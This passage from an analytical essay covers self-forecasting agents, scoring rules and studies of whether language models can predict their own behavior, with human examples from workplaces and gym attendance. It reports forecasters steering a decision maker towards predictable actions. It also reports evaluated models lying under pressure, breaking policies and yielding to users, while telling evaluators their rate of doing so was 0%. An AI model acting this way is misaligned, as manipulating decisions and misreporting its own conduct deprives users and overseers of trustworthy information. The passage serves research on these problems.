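The first term is the gain from moving the report towards the odds, and the second is the gain from moving the odds. A *stop-gradient* makes the training program treat the odds as constant, which removes the second term. The table gives both versions for the Brier score, where G″ is 2 and G′ is 2p - 1. The "partial influence" columns describe a forecaster whose report moves the odds nine tenths of the way from 0.3 to the report.

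| Report p | Own draw, stop-gradient | Own draw, full gradient | Partial influence, stop-gradient | Partial influence, full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | -0.80 | +0.04 | -0.68 |
| 0.3 | 0 | -0.40 | 0 | -0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | -0.04 | -0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0 | +0.60 | -0.10 | +0.44 |

With partial influence, the stop-gradient moves every report towards 0.3, the only accurate one. The full gradient moves the 0.8 report up towards certainty that the agent will go Left, and the other three down towards certainty that it will go Right.

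If an agent draws at its stated odds, the actual probability f(p) equals the report p for every p, so the gradient with the stop-gradient applied is always zero. An agent that starts at 0.3 or 0.8 therefore stays there. Treutlein and Hudson's proof that training converges on an accurate report requires the slope of f to be less than 1 at that report, but here the slope is exactly 1. The stop-gradient removes the pressure towards certainty, but the agent's final odds still depend on where it started.

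Even this holds only for the average gradient. In practice, training often uses single outcomes, which move the report up or down. Suppose each outcome moves the report a tenth of the way towards 1 after a Left and towards 0 after a Right. From 0.3, a Left moves it to 0.37 and a Right to 0.27. The average change is zero because Left has a probability of 0.3, but either outcome changes the report, and with it the probability of Left on the next draw. If this fraction stays constant, the report wanders until it is close to 0 or 1, where further outcomes hardly move it. Starting from 0.3, it ends near 1 with probability 0.3 and near 0 with probability 0.7. Averaging many draws at each step slows this down but doesn't prevent it. If the fraction shrinks quickly enough, the report can settle at a random value in between.

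Sealing the forecast avoids this problem because the report no longer affects the odds. This makes f′ zero, so the full gradient and the stop-gradient are the same, and both push the report towards the acting copy's probability.

A developer can also undo a stop-gradient by accident. Treutlein and Hudson give the example of trying many learning methods and keeping the one with the best total score. Each method might treat the odds as fixed, but the selection would favor methods whose forecasts made events more predictable. Hudson adds that a forecaster might learn from historical data, which it can't influence, and then generalize in an unintended way once its forecasts start to influence events. It might also choose its reports by searching for the highest expected score, however it was trained.

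### When one of the competing forecasters is the actor

Hudson's zero-sum contest rewards each forecaster with its own score minus the average score of its rivals, so none gains by steering a decision maker towards a more predictable action. With two or more forecasters, Hudson proves that honest reporting is an equilibrium and that the decision maker gets the action she most prefers. For the proof, Hudson assumes that every forecaster knows the true odds for every action and that someone else chooses the action.

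Both assumptions fail if one of the forecasters is the agent at the fork. Let the agent report p and act with probability q, while its rival reports r. Under the Brier score, the agent's expected payment is

(r - q)² - (p - q)².

The agent still does best to report its true probability of going Left, r, which earns it (r - q)² on average when the rival forecasts q. If the rival says 30%, the agent can earn 0.49 by always going Left and forecasting Left with certainty. The rival's safest report is 50%. The agent's best response is to flip a coin in private before reporting, then forecast the resulting action with certainty. It earns 0.25 whether it goes Left or Right, and its report is true. But because the coin has already been flipped, the report tells listeners only which action the agent will take, not the odds it used to choose.

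Joint scoring works better if two copies of the agent, given the same information, only forecast what a third will do. If both forecasts are accurate, both copies earn zero whatever odds the third uses, so they don't gain from a more predictable policy. The two-draw score also removes this gain, but it needs two draws instead of one. However, the copies also earn zero if they make the same mistake, so an equal score isn't evidence that they know themselves.

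Hudson tested a version of this idea by training forecasters against frozen copies of their own predictions in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. Forecasters trained in the ordinary way steered the decision maker towards an action that was easy to predict, so they were accurate about the action she chose but increasingly inaccurate about the rest. Training against a copy kept them accurate about all the actions and gave the decision maker better results. When the copy's prediction is identical to the forecaster's, the gradient is almost the same as with a stop-gradient. For an agent forecasting its own unsealed draw, the gradient would therefore again be zero at every report.

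### What self-knowledge requires

An agent has self-knowledge if it can predict the probabilities of its own actions, across many situations, better than an outsider with the same information. One correct forecast could be luck, and even many could rest on general knowledge, since almost anyone could predict that a traveler will avoid a flooded road. Comparing the agent with an outsider tests whether it knows something about itself that it couldn't have known just by understanding the situation.

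Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, ran this comparison with language models. They asked a model about a property of the answer it would give to a prompt, such as whether the number it named would be odd or even. They then ran the prompt in a separate conversation, so the forecast couldn't influence the answer. At first, models did about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues therefore trained each model on about 30,000 examples of its own behavior. They trained a second model on the same examples and compared how well the two predicted the first model's behavior on new tasks.

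Each model usually predicted itself better than the other model did. Llama 3.1 70B was right about itself 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o was right about Llama only 31.8% of the time. Llama being the better forecaster can't explain this, because GPT-4o was also right about itself more often (49.4%) than Llama was right about it (36.6%). With more examples, GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama leveled off at about 35%, still below Llama's accuracy about itself.

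Their test of probabilities is closer to the problem at the fork. If a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict a 70% chance that the second letter of its answer will be "a". On one task of this kind, training a model on its own behavior reduced its average error from 23.0 to 8.7, while training it on another model's behavior reduced the error only to 21.3. The training examples contained only the most likely answer, so the model couldn't have copied these probabilities from them.

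Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on another model's answers, without new examples of self-prediction. Where its behavior had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time. They suggest that a model may predict a property of its answer by internally working out what it would say and then identifying that property.

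The advantage had limits. Models couldn't reliably predict features of long answers, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Llama was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether it would change its answer under pressure from a user, and GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate at predicting the same thing about Llama. Training also didn't clearly improve a model's ability to coordinate with copies of itself, which an agent would need in order to adopt a policy just because its copies would foresee it.

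*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) questions whether the comparison shows introspection. Two models may differ in their training data or in what they learn easily, and these differences could give each an advantage in predicting itself. Testing each pair in both directions rules out greater capability as the explanation, but not these differences. The results of the changed-behavior test are harder to explain this way, though they are only indirect evidence of introspection.

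### Generic answers to personal questions

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, came to a much less favorable conclusion. They tested six small and medium-sized models and three larger ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) from six companies. The larger ones were each tested with and without reasoning, making twelve entries in all. The nine evaluations covered behavior such as lying under pressure, breaking policies and giving in to users. To measure giving in, for example, they recorded how often a model abandoned a correct answer after a user disagreed, separately for each academic subject. They then asked the model to predict those rates and calculated the correlation between its predictions and its behavior. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predicted rates rose and fell exactly in line with the real ones, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

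| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about itself, after seeing its record in other conditions | 0.19 |
| The model, about itself, after seeing the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model, about capable AI agents in general, after seeing the items | 0.28 |
| Other models, each about itself, after seeing the items | 0.35 |
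| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

Showing the target model the items improved predictions of its behavior, but asking it about itself did not. Asking the same question about AI agents in general worked just as well, and other models' answers about themselves predicted the target's behavior better. A separate model given the target's record also made better predictions from it than the target did (a correlation of 0.28 versus 0.19). By this standard, the models' predictions reflect a fair amount of knowledge about how AI systems behave but very little self-knowledge.

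A result like this is weak evidence of self-knowledge if all models behave alike, because a model could then predict its own behavior from general knowledge about models. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the variation was specific to each model. The share was about 4% for academic ability and up to about 97% in simulated tasks where an agent might break a policy. On the two evaluations of this kind, the model's answers about itself correlated with its behavior at 0.11 and 0.22, compared with -0.09 and 0.02 for its answers about AI agents in general. But other models' answers about themselves predicted its behavior about as well or better, at 0.24 and 0.21, so this isn't good evidence of self-knowledge. These tasks also take many steps, and the model saw only the opening when it made its prediction.

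One result is weak evidence that the models have some self-knowledge. After accounting for other models' behavior, a model's item-by-item predictions about itself still correlated with its own behavior (r = 0.12). Blandfort and Pawar point out that this correlation might come from reading the items well, which an outsider could also do.

On the six evaluations where a high rate was harmful, models answering from a description gave themselves rates 15 percentage points lower, on average, than they gave AI agents in general, and often gave themselves exactly zero. Blandfort and Pawar found that a question about "you" tended to produce a statement of policy, such as "I would not", while a question about AI agents produced an estimate of frequency. A statement of policy is a decision rather than a prediction, and an agent with full control over its actions could make "0%" true by deciding on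 it. These models answered "0%" and then gave in to users anyway, so their answers were false as forecasts, whatever intentions they expressed.

The larger models did no better on the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out a small improvement.

The two studies set different tasks. Binder and colleagues trained their models and asked about a feature of one short answer, which a model might work out internally. Blandfort and Pawar mostly tested models without such training, and asked about rates over many cases, which a model can't find by imagining a single answer. When they repeated Binder and colleagues' kind of training, Llama 3.3's accuracy about single answers rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but its correlation for rates only went from 0.18 to 0.19. Knowing one's next answer therefore seems to be a separate ability from knowing one's odds,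 and a self-forecast at the fork requires knowing the odds.

Neither study asked models to forecast odds that they had deliberately chosen. Models without a randomizer rarely match the odds they are told to use, so such a test would need to provide one. Otherwise, the correct forecast would usually be 0% or 100%.

### Training that moves the target

If models don't know their own rates, a developer could try to teach them. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of how often they said yes to various kinds of questions. They then tested how well each model predicted its own *acquiescence gap*, which is how much more often a model affirms a behavior when that means answering "yes" than when it means answering "no". All four improved on new kinds of questions. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the correlation between predicted and actual gaps rose from -0.17 to about 0.7.

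But the training also changed the behavior the models were learning to predict. Llama 3.3's gap moved by 27 percentage points on average and Gemma 4's by 5, so some of what Llama had learned about itself was out of date by the end. Sealing the forecasts can't prevent this, because the change comes from the training rather than from any particular forecast. Forecasting and acting use the same network, so training a model to forecast can also change how it acts.

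Training can also make a model look more self-aware by making its behavior more typical and so easier to predict. On an evaluation of demographic bias, the correlation between Gemma's self-reports and its behavior rose by 0.41. But the correlation between its behavior and other models' average behavior, which contains no information from Gemma, also rose by 0.12. Subtracting this leaves a gain of 0.29 that might be self-knowledge. The gains didn't carry over consistently to other evaluations.

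The developer could measure the behavior again after each round and train the model on the new record, hoping to reach a fixed point where the behavior stops changing. Gemma came close to one after a single round. Or the developer could leave the acting model unchanged and train only a copy to forecast it. The behavior being forecast would then stay the same, but the copy would no longer be the same model as the actor. Its forecasts might be very useful to a shuttle company, but good ones would show what the copy had learned about the original model, which might still be unable to forecast itself.

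## When the receiver wants a commitment or the agent needs secrecy

Suppose a manager asks a worker how likely they are to come in on Saturday. The manager would be glad if the question made the worker more reliable, and doesn't care how well the worker knows themselves. An economist studying absence from work might ask the same question to find out how often people come in when nobody pays them for a forecast. If paying for the forecast made the worker more reliable, it would help the manager but spoil the economist's measurement.

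### What a planner gains from certainty

Suppose booking a substitute costs the manager $100, whether or not the substitute is needed, and an empty shift costs $300. If the worker comes with probability q, not booking one costs $300(1 - q) on average, so the manager should book one whenever q is below 2/3.

| Probability that the worker comes | Best decision | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Book a substitute | $100 |
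| 0.5 | Book a substitute | $100 |
| 0.7 | Don't book | $90 |
| 0.9 | Don't book | $30 |
| 1 | Don't book | $0 |

The manager's expected payoff from each decision is linear in q, and the manager picks the decision with the higher payoff. The manager's best expected payoff is therefore a convex function of q, like the honest-report score G, so no mixture can be better for the manager than both certain outcomes. The same is true for anyone who uses the odds only to choose between actions whose consequences depend on what the worker does.

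The Brier score rewards certainty, which is therefore useful to the manager, but it rewards never coming in as much as always coming in. If it led a worker who would have come in 70% of the time to stay home every Saturday, the manager's expected cost would rise from $90 to $100. A bonus for coming in would correct this.

The manager could instead pass on a tenth of the costs. A worker who reported more than 2/3 would lose $30 by staying home and nothing by coming in, while a worker who reported less would lose $10 either way. This is a proper scoring rule, though not a strictly proper one, because every report above 2/3 pays the same. The manager only needs to know whether the worker's probability of coming in is above 2/3. The $30 loss also gives a worker who reported more than 2/3 a reason to come in.

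The economist has the opposite problem, because the payment can change the behavior the economist wants to measure. In an earlier example, a Brier payment led an agent to go Left 25% of the time instead of its natural 30%. The agent's forecast was accurate, but an economist who relied on it would get the natural rate wrong.

### Forecasts that come true through delay

More predictable work can also be worse for a planner. Most companies would rather have a job that takes either four or eight hours than one that always takes eight, even though the first is less predictable. *Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012) studies a worker who tells a manager what they know about a task, and the manager then predicts how long it will take. The worker can always take longer than their best time but can't finish faster.

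Suppose that at full speed the task takes four or eight hours with equal probability, and that the score is minus the squared error. The pair averages -4 if they predict six hours and work at full speed. They can get a perfect score of 0 by predicting eight hours and taking all eight even when four would be enough.

One of the rules that Bacon and colleagues propose removes this temptation. Let m be the predicted time, T the actual time and 10 hours the longest time allowed. With a constant of 100, the rule pays

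100 - 20T + 2Tm - m².

| Plan | Average score, squared error | Average score, proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Predict 6 hours, work at full speed | -4 | 16 |
| Predict 8 hours, work at full speed | -8 | 12 |
| Predict 8 hours, always take 8 | 0 | 4 |

Once the worker has predicted m hours, each extra hour lowers the score by 20 - 2m points, so finishing sooner raises the score whenever m is below 10. The best prediction is still the average time, M. Predicting M earns 100 - 20M + M² points on average, so the worker gains by being faster but not by being more predictable at the same average time.

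Bacon and colleagues characterize all the differentiable rules with these properties. The worker's score and the manager's score must each be proper for predicting an average. The worker's score, and the sum of the two scores, must never rise when the task takes longer. The condition on the sum stops the pair from agreeing on a generous estimate and a slow pace. IBM had run a system of this kind since 2009, using "Blue Sheets" to record predicted effort and actual completion times and giving top scorers recognition. Its scoring satisfied none of the properties Bacon and colleagues wanted. They found some evidence of collusion in the data, but much of it was self-reported data.

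The solution assumes that workers have no other reason to go slowly, so the score only has to avoid creating one. It also doesn't extend easily to forecasts that workers revise as they go. If the company averaged the scores of all forecasts, the pair could submit many forecasts just before finishing, when they were nearly sure of the time and the company had little use for the information. If it instead required forecasts at fixed intervals, they might work slowly to fit in another one.

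The company must also know which direction it prefers. Shi and colleagues call a mechanism "principal-aligned" if it doesn't encourage acts that harm the person paying for the forecasts. One of their examples of a mechanism that may lack this property is a prediction market on whether a terrorist attack will happen, which might encourage someone to carry one out. With n forecasters, a principal-aligned mechanism may in the worst case have to pay roughly n times as much as one without this protection.

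### Paying people to predict their own conduct

An economist who wants to know what people would do anyway can't use a rule that favors one direction. In *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, Acland and Levy (2014) point out that any payment for truthful predictions of one's own behavior also gives people a reason to change it. They write, "There is no accepted solution to this problem."

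Researchers recruited 120 students and staff at UC Berkeley who said they didn't regularly go to a gym, and analyzed data from 111 of them. All participants could earn $25 for one gym visit in the first week. Over the next four weeks, a treatment group could earn another $100 by going twice a week. Before and after those four weeks, all participants predicted how often they would go in each of five later weeks.

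Acland and Levy paid for these predictions with coupons worth $1, $2, $3, $5 or $7 for each day the holder went to the gym in a particular week. Subjects chose repeatedly between a coupon and various fixed sums. Someone indifferent between a $2 coupon and $6, for example, seems to expect about three visits. After valuing each coupon, subjects also said directly how many days they would go if they held it, with no payment for being right.

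A coupon pays the same for each visit whatever its holder predicted, so nobody gains by making an earlier prediction come true. But the coupon does pay people to go to the gym, so Acland and Levy asked subjects how often they would go *while holding it*. Only one randomly chosen subject's choice was put into effect, so the predictions changed almost nobody's incentives. After the second round of predictions, Acland and Levy surprised every subject with one of the coupons the subjects had valued, which let them compare predicted and actual visits under the same payment.

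The table shows how many more visits a week subjects predicted with a coupon than without one, and how many more they made.

| Payment per visit | Predicted increase | Actual increase |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| $2 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| $3 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| $5 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| $7 | 3.7 | 2.4 |

A $1 coupon changed both what people expected to do and what they did. In the first round, subjects predicted about 1.6 visits in a week without a coupon and 3.3 in a week with one. An economist who used the coupon figure to forecast an ordinary week would have predicted about twice as many visits as the subjects themselves did, and their own estimate was already optimistic.

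Participants predicted they would attend 2.5 to 5.5 times as often as they did in the first round, and 2 to 4 times as often in the second. Acland and Levy attribute this to people underestimating how strongly they will prefer immediate comfort when the day comes.

The coupons can't measure expectations for an ordinary week, because a coupon worth nothing gives subjects no financial reason to think carefully. The amount people would pay for a coupon can also depend on more than how many visits they expect to make. A person who wants to be pushed into exercising might pay extra, while one who dislikes exercise might pay less because the extra visits are a chore. In practice, the coupon values implied about the same number of visits as subjects' direct answers, usually slightly fewer. This is some reason to trust that the unpaid answers reflected what subjects believed, although those beliefs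 were wrong.

Acland and Levy also reported that the $100 offer created a habit that subjects had not foreseen. *Comment on “Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance”* argues that this result rests on misreported estimates and that the correct estimates don't confirm a habit. The criticism concerns attendance after the offer ended, not how far subjects overpredicted their visits.

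Work offers a closer parallel to the manager's problem. In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019), 100 participants chose, over seven weeks, how many tedious transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on a later date. They chose 10–12% fewer tasks when the work was immediate than when it was for a later date. Augenblick and Rabin estimate that participants gave anything in the future a weight of 0.83 relative to the present. Participants also predicted how much immediate work they would later choose, and comparing these predictions with their actual choices gave evidence against the view that people largely foresee this change.

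A large reward for accurate predictions could hide such a result. Suppose a participant predicts 50 tasks, feels like doing only 44 when the day comes, and does 50 to collect the reward. The prediction would look perfect even though the participant misjudged how many tasks they would want to do. An employer might offer the reward to get the six extra tasks. An economist measuring foresight would need to keep the reward too small to change how many tasks the participant does, but a smaller reward also gives the participant less reason to think hard about the prediction.

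### Letting the receiver's device make the draw

A receiver can ensure that the agent's stated probability matches the actual one by making the random draw for the agent. If the agent at the fork submits "30% Left", the receiver's device sends it Left with probability 30% and Right otherwise. Similarly, in some laboratory experiments on games, players enter a probability for each move and a computer uses those probabilities to pick the move.

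A *binding report* that the agent will go Left 30% of the time is an instruction to the device, so the agent cannot break it the way it could break a promise. The receiver therefore has no reason to pay for accuracy, and a flat fee is enough.

The device also makes up for weaknesses in the agent. The language models in Foster's experiment that always took the likelier action could submit 30%, and the action would then have a 30% chance of happening. An agent that tends to ignore unwelcome draws would be unable to ignore them. The device may therefore give a shuttle company everything it needs.

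But the receiver learns only which odds the agent was willing to submit. Without the device, the same agent might go Right every time, either because it can't randomize or because it would rather not go Left. Submitting odds may also differ from making a turn, because the agent chooses the odds once, perhaps after some thought, while an agent that turns unaided every morning makes many separate choices and may react to what happened the day before.

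The receiver could test whether the agent behaves differently without the device by collecting odds for 400 trips, letting the device decide a random 200 and leaving the agent to make the other turns itself. If the agent submitted 30% each time and went Left on about 60 of the device's trips but none of its own, the binding report would have been a poor guide to its unassisted behavior. If it went Left on about 60 of its own trips too, it could evidently produce those odds, but it might only be following the number it had submitted, so the receiver still wouldn't know what it would have done if nobody had asked for odds.

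The receiver also has to control the action. A computer can make a move in a game, but no device can make a worker come to work with probability 0.7. The manager could use a lottery to decide whether to schedule the worker, but a scheduled worker might still not turn up.

### Playing against someone who knows the odds

The manager and the shuttle company want predictable behavior, but an opponent can exploit it. In *matching pennies*, two players each choose Left or Right. Suppose the agent wins 1 if the choices differ and loses 1 if they match, and the opponent knows the agent's probability q of going Left. The opponent will choose whichever action the agent is more likely to take. If q is 0.7, the opponent matches the agent 70% of the time, and the agent's expected payoff is 0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4. For any q, it is

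-|2q - 1|.

This is highest at q = 0.5, where the agent breaks even, and falls to -1 at either end. Now add a Brier payment at scale a. The agent reports its odds accurately, so its expected total is

-|2q - 1| - aq(1 - q).

| Probability of going Left | Total at a = 2 | Total at a = 4 | Total at a = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | -0.50 | -1.00 | -1.50 |
| 0.7 | -0.82 | -1.24 | -1.66 |
| 0.9 | -0.98 | -1.16 | -1.34 |
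| 1 | -1.00 | -1.00 | -1.00 |

To find the best odds for any a, let d = |2q - 1|, the distance from an even mixture. Since q(1 - q) = (1 - d²)/4, the total becomes -a/4 - d + ad²/4. This is convex in d, so its maximum is at d = 0 or d = 1. The total is -a/4 for an even mixture (d = 0) and -1 for always taking the same action (d = 1). The agent therefore mixes evenly when a is below 4, becomes fully predictable when a is above 4, and is indifferent when a is exactly 4. If the stakes of the game were s instead of 1, the threshold would be 4s.

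The agent's behavior changes suddenly as the payment rises, so a scorer who raised it from 1 to 3 would see no effect and might wrongly conclude that a payment of 5 was also safe. An agent that tried only small changes to its odds might not switch even at 5, because a small step away from 0.5 always loses more in the game than it gains from the score. At a = 6, the total starts to rise only once one action has a probability above 2/3, and it exceeds the total for an even mixture only above 5/6.

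The two-draw score would leave the agent's total at -|2q - 1| at any payment scale, so it would keep mixing evenly.

### Revealing the odds or the draw

An agent that mixes evenly can tell its opponent so without lowering its expected payoff, because the opponent will still match it only half the time. But if the agent has already flipped its coin and reveals that it will go Left, it loses 1. Both forecasts would be truthful, since the probability of Left is 50% before the flip and 100% after the coin has come up Left.

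As in the contest with a rival forecaster, the Brier score rewards the agent for flipping the coin first and then reporting the result, and this report hides the agent's odds. The agent does no worse in the game if only the scorer hears the report, because the opponent still faces a fair coin. If the opponent learns of each report before it moves, the agent loses every round.

A scorer who wants the odds should therefore ask for them before the agent draws. The agent can publish its cutoff, but must keep the random number hidden until it has moved. To let the scorer check that it didn't pick a convenient number later, the agent can hand over the number in a sealed envelope before the turn, to be opened afterwards. If a program generates the numbers from a starting value, the agent must hide that value for as long as it uses the sequence, because anyone who knows the program and the value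 can work out all the later draws.

An agent may want to publish its odds but keep its draws secret. The inspector who patrols one of two roads, for example, wants drivers to know the odds of a patrol on each road but not which road comes next. A binding report to a trusted device would make the published odds credible, and the draw would stay secret if the device showed each night's road only to the inspector.
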